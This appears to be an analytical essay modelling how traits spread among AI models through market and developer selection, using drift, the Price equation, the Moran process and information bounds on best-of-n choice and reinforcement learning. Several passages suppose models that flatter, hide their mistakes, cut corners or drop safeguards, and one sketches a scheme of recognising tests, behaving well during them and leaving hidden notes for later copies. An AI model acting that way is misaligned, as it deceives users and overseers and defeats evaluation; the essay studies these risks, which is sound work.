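Fruit of Preterition treats each generation as a message sent over a noisy line. Fitness differences set each variant's expected share of the next generation, and chance in who reproduces moves the actual share away from it. In a population of 100, chance typically moves the share of a trait that half the members have by about five percentage points per generation, while selection with a coefficient s of 0.1 moves it by only 2.4 points. With 10,000 members, chance typically moves it by about half a point, so the effect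 of selection is easy to see.

The relevant number is the *effective population size*, Nₑ, which is the number of independently reproducing members that would show as much drift as the real population. It can be far smaller than the actual number of members. If an operator runs 10,000 agents that were all copied from the same five, the effective population size is much closer to five than to 10,000.

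Information theory has a standard formula for how much a line with random noise can carry. Applied to selection, with V as the variance of log fitness, it gives a maximum of

½ log₂(1 + NₑV) bits per generation

The product NₑV is the signal-to-noise ratio. If members typically differ in fitness by about 10%, V is about 0.01. An effective population of 100 can then gain half a bit per generation, and one of 10,000 can gain 3.3 bits, which is less than seven times as much.

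For small signal-to-noise ratios, this formula agrees with the bound of Hledík, Barton and Tkačik for plain copying. For large ratios it gives much lower values, because it treats the population as transmitting only one number, the share of one trait. A genome with many reshuffled positions can transmit many numbers. The formula also assumes bell-shaped noise of constant size, which is wrong when a trait is very rare or nearly fixed, and it leaves out sexual reproduction.

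Selection can spread a trait even when its effect in any one generation is too small to distinguish from chance, because it favors the trait every generation, while chance can make the trait either more or less common. Over many generations, selection outweighs chance if Nₑs, the effective population size times the trait's advantage, is well above 1, and chance outweighs selection if it is well below 1. In an effective population of 100, a 10% advantage will therefore usually cause a trait to spread in the long run once it is reasonably common, but a 0.1% advantage will usually have little effect.

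### Does any universal limit exist?

The essay *No Speed Limit For Evolution* criticises both Worden and MacKay and argues that no overall limit is in sight. Worden's limit grows with the logarithm of the selection pressure, but nothing in theory keeps that pressure low, and some organisms experience enormous selection pressures. Selection among sperm can also change a population's genes without any animal dying or failing to reproduce. One of Yudkowsky's commenters disputes this, saying that a sperm's DNA has almost no effect on whether it reaches the egg. The essay calls MacKay's model more convincing but notes that random mating is not the fastest way to evolve. It adds that both ignore cultural inheritance and genetic engineering, which can change a population without selection.

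The essay is right that no fixed number of bits per generation applies to everything that reproduces. A population gets one bit from keeping half its members, whether they are made of RNA or silicon. Each additional bit requires halving the fraction kept, so even keeping one candidate in a million gives only about twenty bits. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post calculated that a species would need about 8.6 billion offspring per pair to reach 32 bits per generation.

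Software candidates are far easier to produce than offspring, and a developer could generate a million variants and keep the best one. But the developer would have to test all of them, and each further bit of selection would double the number of tests. The essay suggests that the most obvious limit on evolution is the number and type of experiments that can run at the same time. A developer with a fixed evaluation budget would face that limit in practice.

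### Which bound applies where

The bounds apply to different populations and measure different things, so most of them can hold at once.

| Conditions | Most that selection can do in one generation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Members copy themselves whole, and drift is small | Gain log₂(1/f) bits, or log₂(w_max/w̄) with graded fitness | Keeping 10 of 100 gives 3.3 bits |
| Members recombine freely, and many small effects add up | Improve a number of positions per member of the order of √G | With G at 10,000, keeping half improves about 40 positions |
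| Any finite population, counting its entire make-up | Gain kN⟨C⟩ bits | Filling 100 places from 10 survivors gives at most 332 bits |
| One trait, plain copying, noticeable drift | Gain about ½ log₂(1 + NₑV) bits | With Nₑ at 100 and V at 0.01, half a bit |

Worden's limit belongs in the first row. He claimed that it also holds for sexual species, but that depends on how strongly genes interact. The simulations show that it fails when genes act independently. The table omits the 25-megabyte estimate because that estimate uses a limit for plain copying on a species that recombines.

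The first row also covers an operator who copies prompts or model parameters whole, unless the population is so small that drift matters. (A later section covers some ways of combining AI systems that resemble recombination.) If the operator keeps 10 of 100 agents, a single round can fix a trait that ten of them already have, provided that the trait is what ranks them highest, but not a trait that only one agent has, since the other nine survivors would lack it.

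## How long would a trait take to spread among AI systems?

If the carriers of a trait leave 10% more copies than their rivals each generation, the trait takes about 96 generations to go from 1% of a population to 99%. That is about three months for agents that an operator replaces daily, and sixteen years for products replaced every two months. Both figures assume a steady advantage and ignore chance, which matters a lot when only a few companies build the leading models.

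### From an advantage to a number of generations

The calculation is simplest with odds, meaning the number of carriers divided by the number of rivals. If a carrier leaves 1 + s copies for every copy a rival leaves, the odds multiply by 1 + s in each generation, whatever the current share. The number of generations, t, is therefore

t = ln(final odds / starting odds) / ln(1 + s)

A trait that spreads from a 1% share to a 99% share goes from odds of 1:99 to odds of 99:1, a 9,801-fold increase (natural logarithm 9.19). If the odds multiply by 1 + s each generation, this takes about 924 generations when s is 0.01, 96 when s is 0.1, and 13 when s is 1.

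A trait's share rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. With s at 0.1, the trait takes 24 generations to go from 1% to 9%, another 48 to reach 91%, and 24 more to reach 99%. A trait that starts in one system in a million first needs 97 generations to reach 1%. *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* says that a gene with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread, about what the formula gives for a population of 100,000.

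An advantage rarely stays constant, and a fluctuating advantage spreads a trait more slowly than its average suggests. In a numerical example by Lo and Zhao, whose model compares selection with learning, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers is multiplied by 1.5 in 60% of generations and by 2/3 in the other 40%. Because these factors multiply across generations, the average of their logarithms determines the speed. The trait therefore spreads as fast as it would with a constant s of 0.084, about half the 0.17 implied by the average factor of 1.17.

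If one member in 10,000 carries the trait at the start, that population needs about 145 generations to recover 99% of the growth it was losing through outdated behaviour. The time falls to 22 generations if the other members can learn, closing a tenth of the gap each generation and passing on what they learned. It falls to 6.2 generations if they also try out a new variant of themselves each generation. The times in the rest of this section are for selection alone.

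The formula also gives the time a population takes to lose a good trait. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models AI systems that use part of their resources to help people and leave fewer copies as a result. If helping reduces a system's copies by 5% and nobody rewards it, the ratio of helpers to non-helpers falls to about 8% of its starting value in 50 generations. A population that starts with 99% helpers would have 88% after 50 generations and 37% after 100.

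### Generations in calendar time

For agents and prompts, the operator decides how long a generation lasts. A generation's length is less obvious for commercial models, because releases are frequent and old versions stay in use. According to 新智元's Chinese news report *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), Anthropic released eight flagship models and OpenAI six between the start of 2026 and 22 September. Ten Chinese developers released at least 28 more, so a new flagship appeared about every six days.

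That figure measures how often new variants arrive, but a generation is longer than the gap between variants. Anthropic's average gap between models fell from 46 days in the first half of the year to 26 in the second, but those models belong to several product lines sold side by side. Within the Opus line, version 4.8 came out on 28 May, version 5 on 24 July and version 5.5 on 22 September, gaps of 57 and 60 days.

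Usage data suggest a similar generation length. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reports data from Vercel, whose gateway passes software developers' requests on to many AI models. Models there have a half-life of six weeks. *No Evolutions* suggests counting a generation as over when the newcomers add up to one whole population. If a model's traffic declines at a steady percentage rate and halves in six weeks, a generation takes 8.7 weeks, or 61 days. Vercel's customers can switch models easily, though, and large companies with long contracts presumably take longer.

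Lo and Zhao's coevolution paper instead counts one cycle of training and deployment as a generation and puts its length at three months to a year. The table shows how long a trait takes to spread from 1% to 99% at several generation lengths.

| Length of a generation | s = 0.01 | s = 0.1 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 38 days | 4 days | 13 hours |
| One day | 2.5 years | 3 months | 13 days |
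| Two months | 154 years | 16 years | 2.2 years |
| One year | 924 years | 96 years | 13 years |

In the table, s is an advantage per generation, so faster releases shorten the time only if users make a fresh choice at each release, which they may not manage to do. Suppose users move towards flattering products at a pace that raises the odds by 10% every two months. If developers start releasing monthly instead of every two months, users have half as long to react to each version, s drops to about 0.05, and the trait still takes sixteen years to spread.

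IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), relaying CNBC's reporting, describes a week in September when Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all released models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that everyone was speeding up. Corporate buyers were spending a lot of time and money comparing prices and abilities, and the head of the AI startup Runpod called "model fatigue" a real problem. Such fatigue weakens selection when buyers become too tired to compare products.

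Selection can be very slow when variants differ only slightly in success, even if all of them are already present. Lo and Zhao simulated what happens when people stop penalising AI systems that serve only themselves. In three cases, the population typically took between 600 and 2,200 AI generations to come close to the mix of behaviours that selection favoured under the new conditions. They assumed 50 AI generations per human generation, so the fastest case would take about three centuries.

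### The Price equation

So far a system has either had the trait or lacked it. Many traits vary by degree, such as how often a chatbot flatters, and successors may differ from the systems they derive from. The Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price published in the 1970s, covers both complications. Let z be a system's value for the trait, w the number of successors it leaves, and z′ the average trait value of those successors. A bar marks the population average. Then

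change in z̄ = Cov(w/w̄, z) + average of (z′ − z) over parents, counting each parent once per successor

The covariance is the *selection term*. It is positive when systems with more of the trait leave more successors. The other part, the *transmission term*, measures how much successors differ from their parents.

Suppose four chatbots flatter in 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of their answers, for an average of 50%. The operator makes no copies of the first, one each of the second and third, and two of the fourth. If the copies are exact, their average is (40 + 60 + 80 + 80)/4 = 65%, so the selection term is 15 percentage points. If the operator also adjusts each copy to flatter 10 percentage points less often than its parent, the transmission term is −10 percentage points and the average rises by only 5.

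Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives the equation and then asks what changes when AI systems design their own successors. DNA mutations are small and random, so the transmission term for most biological traits is small in any one generation. An AI system might design a successor that has little in common with it, which would make the term large. With exact copying, average fitness can never fall. In Harris's model it can fall towards zero, for example if each program designs a single successor that is less successful than itself. (A later section discusses redesign between releases.)

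The w/w̄ in the selection term means that only success relative to others counts. *No Evolutions* gives the example of a gene that saves its whole species from extinction but doesn't become more common, because every member benefits equally. Lo and Zhao reach the same conclusion about helpful AI. A system that makes people richer or healthier also helps its rivals, since people then have more to spend on all AI systems. Helpfulness spreads only if people favour the particular systems that helped them.

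### How far selection can move an average

A covariance equals a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, which measure how widely the two quantities vary. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, selection alone can change the average of a trait by at most

σ_w × σ_z per generation

where σ_w is the standard deviation of relative fitness, w/w̄, and σ_z is the standard deviation of the trait. For example, if σ_w is 0.2 and half of the systems have a yes-or-no trait, σ_z is 0.5, so the trait's share can move by at most ten percentage points in one generation. It moves that much only if the trait explains every difference in success, with carriers leaving 1.2 times the average number of copies and rivals 0.8 times. If the correlation between trait and success is 0.1, the share moves by one point.

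The limit is useful because it holds for every trait, including ones nobody has thought to test for. An observer can calculate it knowing only how unevenly the products are growing.

For a yes-or-no trait with share p, σ_z is √(p(1 − p)), which is largest when p is one half. At a share of 1%, σ_z is about 0.1, and the limit is two percentage points per generation, compared with ten at a share of one half. If σ_w stays at 0.2, applying the limit to each generation in turn shows that selection needs at least 14 generations to take a trait from 1% to 99%, or 28 months if a generation lasts two months. Real traits will usually take much longer, because carriers would at first need to leave about three times as many copies as their rivals to match that pace.

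Even a trait that correlates strongly with success spreads slowly if success hardly varies. *No Evolutions* describes a hypothetical self-copying machine with an inherited flaw that lets it copy itself in 999.99999 seconds instead of 1,000. The flaw perfectly predicts which machines copy faster, but the advantage is so small that the flaw would need around a billion rounds of copying to spread, which would take tens of thousands of years.

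When successors differ from their parents, the limit applies to the gap between the actual average and the average that revisions alone would produce if every system left the same number of successors. Selection can make the two differ by at most σ_w times the standard deviation of z′. Suppose a developer's revisions would lower the rate of flattery by 15 points per generation, and this limit allows selection to add back at most ten. Flattery must then fall by at least five points per generation, however much users like it. If all systems are equally successful, σ_w is zero and revisions alone determine the average.

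*A geometric speed limit for acceleration by natural selection in evolutionary processes* (Hoshino, Nagayama and colleagues, 2022) takes the opposite approach, calculating the effect of selection exactly and putting a limit on the effect of mutation. It measures a trait's speed in standard deviations of the trait per unit of time. Selection contributes the correlation between the trait and the growth rate, multiplied by the standard deviation of growth rates. The actual speed can differ from that contribution by at most the standard deviation of the growth that mutation causes.

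The limit is geometric because one can draw the trait and the growth rate as two arrows, with their correlation as the cosine of the angle between them. If the arrows are at right angles, selection doesn't change the trait. In simulations where selection was much stronger than mutation, this limit was tighter than the more general one early on, while the population was still far from equilibrium, so it is most informative when a population has just begun to change. However, using it also requires knowing the correlation between the particular trait and the growth rate.

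### Chance among a few competitors

In the formulas above, the number of successors a system leaves depends only on its quality. In reality, a good product can fail because of a lawsuit or a badly timed outage, and when only a few systems compete, such accidents may decide the outcome.

The Moran process is a standard model of how a trait spreads. A population has N members, and at each step one member is copied and another, picked at random, disappears. A member with relative fitness r = 1 + s is r times as likely as a rival to be copied. The process ends when every member has the trait or none does.

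Whenever the number of carriers changes, it is r times as likely to go up by one as to go down by one. It follows that the quantity (1/r)ⁱ, where i is the number of carriers, stays the same on average from step to step. It starts at 1/r with a single carrier. It ends at (1/r)ᴺ if the trait takes over and at 1 if the trait dies out. Setting the start equal to the average of the two endings gives the probability that one carrier's trait takes over:

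probability of fixation = (1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/rᴺ)

When r is exactly 1, the probability is 1/N.

| Members | 10% worse (r = 0.9) | Neutral (r = 1) | 10% better (r = 1.1) | Twice as fit (r = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16% | 20% | 24% | 52% |
| 20 | 1.5% | 5% | 11% | 50% |
| 100 | 0.0003% | 1% | 9% | 50% |

With five competitors, a 10% advantage raises a variant's chance of taking over from 20% to only 24%, and a 10% disadvantage lowers it to 16%. With a hundred competitors, the better variant still usually dies out, but the worse one has almost no chance of taking over. A market with few competitors is therefore poor at removing traits that users mildly dislike.

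*No Evolutions* gives a gene with a 3% advantage a 6% chance of taking over, twice what the Moran process gives in a large population. The Moran figure is lower because members vary more in the number of copies they leave, so luck plays a larger role. Both figures are for a trait that arises once. If the same useful trait arises separately twenty times in a large population, with a 9% chance each time, the chance that it takes over at least once is about 85%.

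A trait can also spread quickly by chance. When a neutral trait in the Moran process spreads from one carrier to all N members of a population, it takes N − 1 generations on average. With five members, that is four generations, or eight months if each generation lasts two months. The limits on selection don't apply here, because selection isn't spreading the trait.

### Why a million copies can count as one member

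Drift depends on the effective population size, Nₑ. Copies of one model mostly succeed or fail together, so Nₑ can be as small as five even though the industry runs millions of copies of its models.

Lo and Zhao include shared failures in their coevolution model. They group AI instances into lineages that share data, infrastructure and model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. A flaw in the weights, a hardware shortage or a coordinated shutdown can then hit every instance of a lineage in the same generation. Their example is the roughly 10,000 agents that OpenAI ran at once on a mathematical problem in September 2026. They use shared failures to explain why a lineage might gain from helping people, who can restore it afterwards. They do not calculate an effective population size, but shared failures affect drift in a similar way.

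Suppose half of a population has a neutral trait. Chance typically moves the trait's share by 0.05 percentage points per generation if the population has a million independent members, and by 22 points if it has five. If each of the five is a model with 200,000 running copies, the population has a million instances, but the share still typically moves by 22 points because a model that loses its market loses all its copies.

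Partial dependence has nearly the same effect. Under a standard statistical formula, m members whose fates have a pairwise correlation of c are equivalent to m/(1 + (m − 1)c) independent members. A million copies with a correlation of only 0.1 are therefore equivalent to about ten independent copies. Adding more copies hardly changes this number, since it can never exceed 1/c.

In their main analysis, Lo and Zhao let the instances of a lineage choose their actions independently. Some help people while others serve only themselves, so the lineage is prepared for both good and bad times. In an appendix, they assume instead that all instances act alike. The lineage then loses the benefit of mixing, and selection favours either full helpfulness or none. Even when instances choose independently, they are not independent for the purpose of drift, because a failure of the shared weights still affects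 all of them.

The right number also depends on where the trait comes from. An operator may run a thousand agents on one model, each with its own prompt. These agents could count as up to a thousand independent members of the population for a trait that comes from the prompt, such as an instruction to be brief, but they count as only one for a trait that comes from the model's weights.

Market data give a rough idea of how few independent competitors there are. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* describes a service with hundreds of models and more than 200,000 customer teams, where high-volume workloads use over 30 models on average. Yet Vercel's *AI Gateway production index July 2026* (2026) reports that DeepSeek alone processed 22.6% of the gateway's tokens in June 2026, and Google slightly more.

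Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's share, adding up the squares and dividing 1 by the total. For ten companies with equal shares, the result is ten. The shares of DeepSeek and Google alone keep this number below ten, however many small developers divide up the rest. It shows that a count of models overstates the number of independent members, though it isn't the same as Nₑ, which also depends on how the companies' success varies over time.

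The number of developers at the frontier may be even smaller. The research group Epoch AI lists the models that set a new record on its index of AI capabilities. The first five reasoning models on the list, starting with OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024, all came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. If other companies imitate the leading model, a quirk from one of a few developers can spread to most of the industry.

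### Harmful traits in successful models

The selection term of the Price equation includes hitchhiking because a covariance measures whether carriers of a trait leave more successors, regardless of whether the trait causes this. Hoshino and colleagues' result likewise implies that a trait changes faster the more closely it correlates with growth.

A hitchhiking trait may even be a handicap. Suppose a new model is capable enough to leave 50% more copies than its rivals, but its habit of hiding its mistakes reduces its number of copies by 5%. Its overall advantage is 1.5 × 0.95 − 1, or 42.5%. The model would go from 1% to 99% of the population in 26 generations, compared with 23 without the habit, and nearly every system would then hide its mistakes.

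In animals, hitchhiking mostly affects genes that lie close together on a chromosome, because sexual reproduction separates the others within a few generations. Copying a whole AI model keeps all of its traits together. Suppose fifty unwanted quirks have no effect on sales, and each is present in one model out of five. The winning model will carry ten of the quirks on average, and any it carries will reach fixation with it. Each quirk has a 20% chance of fixation, the same as a neutral variant that starts equally common in the Moran process, but it spreads at the speed of the winning model.

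The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM 5.2 on 16 June 2026 as a model for long tasks, at about a fifth of the price of Anthropic's Opus 4.8. By the end of the month, its daily volume on Vercel's gateway had grown about fiftyfold, and it had processed 76% of the June tokens for all GLM models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, previously the fastest model in Vercel's data to displace its own predecessors, did not reach a similar share until its second month. Customers presumably chose GLM 5.2 for its price and abilities. If it also had a habit that earlier versions lacked, most GLM traffic went to a model with that habit within two weeks, whether or not any customer had noticed it.

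### Which inputs are known

The length of a generation is the input we know best. Release dates are public, operators know how often they replace their agents, and usage data show how quickly customers switch systems. We can also use market shares to estimate σ_w, the spread in relative fitness, which a later section discusses.

The starting share, p₀, is usually a guess, since developers rarely test for traits they haven't thought of. The predicted time depends on p₀ only through its logarithm, which limits the effect of a wrong guess. When the trait is rare and s is 0.1, overestimating p₀ by a factor of ten makes the predicted time too short by 24 generations. A tenfold error in s matters far more, since it changes the predicted time almost tenfold.

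For most traits, s is also a guess, and so is the transmission term, which depends on what developers decide to change. Lo and Zhao say that several quantities in their model, including the risk of shared failures, "remain difficult to estimate", and they present the model's thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

More sales data won't necessarily help. With five independent competitors and a trait held by half the market, a selection coefficient (s) of 0.1 moves the trait's share by 2.4 points per generation, while chance typically moves it by 22 points. Separating the two effects would take hundreds of generations, but the trait would normally take over or die out within a handful. A developer can do better by showing versions of a model with and without the trait to thousands of users who choose independently. This test measures user preference, which only partly determines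 which models survive.

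## Can selection build harmful behaviour, or only choose among what developers supply?

The formulas so far give the time a trait takes to spread once some system has it, but they don't explain how a harmful trait first arises. Choosing among finished models is a weak way to create one. A developer who picks the best of 27 candidates supplies at most 3.4 bits of selection, while a single training run can draw on millions of bits. Most harmful behaviour therefore probably begins in training, and competition between models then affects how common it becomes.

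### Why companies do not evolve

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Yudkowsky argues that competition for limited resources isn't enough to produce evolution. Companies compete, some fail, and a few spin off new companies. But a spin-off resembles its parent only loosely, because much of a company's character comes from its leaders, who can't be copied into the new company. DNA can preserve an improvement for millions of generations, but if a company has little in common with its great-great-grandparent, selection can build on earlier changes for only about four generations before they fade.

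Without faithful copying, selection only removes failures. Stars that explode soon after they form are rarer in the night sky than stars that burn for a long time. This doesn't make later stars burn longer, because they inherit nothing from the survivors. Yudkowsky doesn't expect astronomers to find that stars contain complicated machinery that helps them last.

The complicated features that help companies last come from their designers rather than from selection. A founder can introduce a thousand-bit plan in one step, and selection by bankruptcy adds only a few bits to it. Yudkowsky compares this to general relativity, where most of the evidence needed went into identifying one equation as worth considering, and little more was needed to move it from a serious possibility to near certainty.

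A commenter objected that companies copy each other's successful ideas without reproducing. Another replied that they do this less often than one might think, since few American manufacturers had adopted statistical quality control even after its advocates promoted it for half a century.

### Do AI model families meet the conditions?

Yudkowsky ends the essay with a list of conditions that together let selection build complex adaptations. Families of AI models meet some of them easily.

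| Condition | Do AI model families meet it? |
|---|---|
| Members replicate | Yes. Developers copy models and derive new versions from them |
| Members differ substantially | Partly. Rival models differ, but similar data and methods keep them alike |
| Members differ substantially in how much they reproduce | Yes. Traffic for GLM 5.2 grew about fiftyfold within two weeks of its release |
| The same characteristics keep leading to success | Partly. Ability helps consistently, but tastes and prices change |
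| Inheritance is faithful over many generations | Yes for exact copies, doubtful for retrained versions |
| New members often replace much of the population | Yes, about every two months |
| All of this continues for many generations | Not yet |

The clearest shortfall is in the number of generations. Even at today's pace of one every two months, the four years since ChatGPT's release would contain only 24. Suppose five developers compete and every model in each generation derives from a single winner of the previous one. Each generation then supplies log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information, and 24 generations supply 56 bits. That is about half the number needed to find the 23-letter phrase on Dawkins's combination lock, and it assumes that every bit contributes to the same goal.

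Retraining further reduces the information that selection can accumulate. Some traits survive it, as OpenAI's goblin metaphors did for several releases. But if a model has little in common with its ancestor four versions back, selection can accumulate only about 9 bits, enough to single out one possibility in 625. A complicated strategy is unlikely to arise that way unless something other than selection produces most of it.

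Deployed agents come closer to meeting the conditions. An operator who replaces agents every hour goes through 8,760 generations a year and can copy prompts without error. Variation may be missing, however, because someone or something must keep producing useful new prompts.

Removing one of the conditions for cumulative selection can be enough to prevent it. Yudkowsky describes a proposal by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, to encrypt the building instructions of self-copying machines so that one wrong bit would scramble them completely. A damaged machine could then never pass on a slightly different design. An AI operator could do something similar by checking that every running agent has exactly the approved weights and prompt. This would stop accidental changes from spreading, but it would not affect developers' deliberate changes, which supply most of the variation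 among models.

### When one step is enough

The commenter who raised the example of self-copying machines with a broken stop circuit accepted that Yudkowsky's conditions may be necessary for building complex structures, but argued that selection can have drastic results without building any. Machines with the broken circuit can take over without further improvement, and such faults arise easily because a circuit can break in many ways.

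The commenter's other example was the economist Robin Hanson's description of space colonists who use up shared resources in a race to expand. Selection need not make these colonists more sophisticated. If a few exist at the start, their kind will eventually dominate the frontier because they get there first.

Many undesirable traits in AI systems resemble the broken circuit. Flattery, needless length and corner-cutting are simple, and some candidates usually show them already. The same is true of lacking a safeguard, such as the habit of asking before deleting files. If any of these traits helps a model win, one round of selection can make it universal.

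Selection is less likely to produce an elaborate strategy if its parts are useless on their own. A scheme might have five parts, including recognising a test, behaving well during it, and leaving hidden notes for later copies. If each part occurs independently in one candidate in ten, all five occur together in one candidate in 100,000. A developer who tests 27 candidates then has a 0.03% chance of finding one with the whole scheme, and candidates with only some of the parts gain nothing from them.

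The odds are much higher if each part by itself helps a candidate win. The developer then has a 94% chance of finding the first part in at least one of 27 candidates. If that candidate wins and the next 27 inherit the part, the chance of finding the second part is again 94%, and selection could assemble the whole scheme in about five release cycles. The risk that selection among models will produce an elaborate strategy therefore depends mainly on whether partial versions of the strategy also help a model get selected.

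An elaborate strategy also need not be rare. Language models learn from large amounts of human writing, much of it about deception, and a capable model may be able to work out a complicated plan when one would be useful. Selection then only has to favour models inclined to make such plans. That inclination could be common, in which case it would take few bits of selection to spread.

### How far can picking the best candidate go?

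Suppose a developer's training process could produce many different models, and rank all of them by score from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A random candidate is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale. The best of n candidates falls below a point u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so the winner's probability density is n uⁿ⁻¹. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of information gained, is the average of ln(n uⁿ⁻¹) over possible winners:

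∫₀¹ n uⁿ⁻¹ ln(n uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n nats

Researchers often use this formula for language models that write n answers and keep the best one, and many treated it as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. In their simplest example, a model gives one of two equally likely answers. The gain can't exceed ln 2, or one bit, however many answers the model draws, but the formula's value grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when every possible result is so improbable that the same one hardly ever comes up twice. This condition presumably holds for whole models, since two training runs rarely give identical weights.

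For 27 candidates, the formula gives 3.30 − 0.96 = 2.33 nats, or 3.4 bits. The bound of log₂(1/f) for keeping one candidate in 27 is higher, at 4.8 bits, because it measures how far the choice narrows that particular group of candidates. The lower figure compares the released model with what the developer's process would have produced without selection, so it leaves out the luck of which 27 candidates the process produced.

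The limit rises slowly as candidates are added, from 4.0 bits for 43 candidates to 8.5 bits for a thousand. Beirami and colleagues also show that the best of n candidates beats a random one at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 96% when n is 27.

A related limit is easier to use for judging the risk of a particular trait. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the bound to other measures of how far the distribution shifts. One of these formulas, taken to its extreme, gives ln n, which means that picking the best of n candidates can make no result more than n times as likely. If 1% of possible candidates have a trait, the best of 27 therefore has it with a probability of at most 27%. The exact maximum is 24%, the chance that at least one of the 27 has it. For a trait found in one candidate in a million, the maximum is 0.003%.

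The number 27 comes from a real case. Chatbot Arena is a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and developers value a high place in its rankings. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, sampled contests on the site and found that Meta had 27 private variants there in March 2025, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. Counting another 16 on the site's leaderboard for image tasks, the total was 43. Google had ten private variants on the main site between January and March. The site let such companies withdraw scores they didn't like and publish only the best. (Several of the researchers work at Cohere, a competitor, and they disclose that Cohere also submitted models.)

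The researchers couldn't see the private scores, and the site doesn't guarantee that the public can use the ranked version of a model. So 3.4 bits is the most that Meta could have gained if it had chosen among the 27 only by their scores on the main leaderboard.

Part of any such gain is luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. If chance and real quality contribute equally to the differences between candidates, about half of the winner's lead over the average candidate is due to luck.

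Training on the same users' questions had a much clearer effect. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned models on a fixed number of examples and varied the proportion that came from Chatbot Arena. Raising that proportion from zero to 70% increased the models' win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a benchmark that closely tracks the site's rankings. The added data did little to improve performance on other tasks. Private testing can also supply data for this kind of training, because each variant on the site collects more users' questions for its developer.

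### How much information does training supply?

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a scorer grades the attempt, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make well-graded attempts more likely. One attempt is an *episode*. If the grade is only pass or fail and the model passes with probability p, an episode carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

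A pass-or-fail grade provides one bit of information when the model passes half the time and 0.47 bits when it passes a tenth of the time. The essay *bits per sample*, on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, compares this with supervised learning, which shows the model the correct answer and provides −log₂ p bits, where p is the model's chance of success. For a model that succeeds once in 100,000 tries, the correct answer provides 16.6 bits and a grade only 0.0002. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* reports that the results of 60 training runs on memorising random numbers agreed with the predicted difference between the two methods.

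Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates the information in a training run by counting one bit per episode. Its own run used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, or about 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used 5.3 million episodes, or 5.3 million bits by the same count. Thinking Machines also found that reinforcement learning worked as well when it trained only a small add-on of about three million numbers as when it trained all eight billion of a model's weights. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning gives a model little information to store.

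Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, supplies far more information per token than pass-or-fail grading. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) puts the maximum for pre-training at about 16 bits per token early on and about 3 bits for most of the process. A pass-or-fail grade gives less than one bit per 10,000 tokens on a long reasoning task, and less than one bit per million tokens on the longest agent tasks.

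| Process | Most information it can supply |
|---|---|
| Choosing the best of 27 finished models | 3.4 bits |
| Thinking Machines' mathematics run | 320,000 bits |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning | 5.3 million bits |
| Pre-training on 10¹³ tokens at 3 bits each | 30 trillion bits |

These are upper limits, and a model may learn much less than the training signal contains. They also depend on how developers design the reward. The Oxford Martin essay notes that partial credit can carry more than one bit, although a model might not be able to use much of the extra detail. According to *sft v rl* (2025), a reward for every token could carry information that grows with the length of the episode. The bits in a training run also cover thousands of problems, so only a few may concern any one trait.

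Two experiments measured how much of the information ends up in the model. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a four-billion-weight model for 102,400 episodes in each of four subjects. They then taught a copy of the original model to imitate the trained one by adjusting only 3,984 numbers, each rounded to one of five values. The imitation kept 84% to 97% of the trained model's accuracy, and its entire difference from the original fitted into 3,426 to 7,987 bits, depending on the subject. That is at least a thousand times the information that choosing the best of 27 can supply.

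Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went further. They raised a model's score on school mathematics problems from 76% to 91% by reinforcement learning that changed only 13 numbers, which take up 208 bits. Supervised training with the same 13 numbers reached 83%. At 3.4 bits per release cycle, selection among finished models would need about 62 cycles to supply 208 bits, or ten years at two months each. (The real requirement could be smaller, since many different settings of the 13 numbers may work equally well.)

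Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only needed to change its style, for instance by writing longer answers. The result was weaker for Llama models than for Qwen models, whose pre-training may have included similar problems. All the tests were in mathematics, so they don't show how small a change would produce a harmful habit. But if changing thirteen numbers can bring out an existing ability, it can probably bring out some existing bad habits too.

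*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) explains why so few bits have such a large effect. Pre-training bits concern every word in a text, most of which are irrelevant to success at a task, while every bit of reward concerns success. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce strong gains in as few as ten steps, but only where the desired behaviour is a few bits away from what the model already does. The argument assumes that the reward measures exactly what the developer wants. If the reward also favours an unwanted habit, training will strengthen that habit just as efficiently.

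Reinforcement learning is close to a form of selection, and it meets Yudkowsky's conditions better than competition between companies does. The attempts differ, the reward makes some of them more frequent, and the weights carry each change into the next step. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps. The large number of attempts also helps rare behaviour get started. A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 episodes would occur about 53 times in 5.3 million, and the reward could reinforce it each time.

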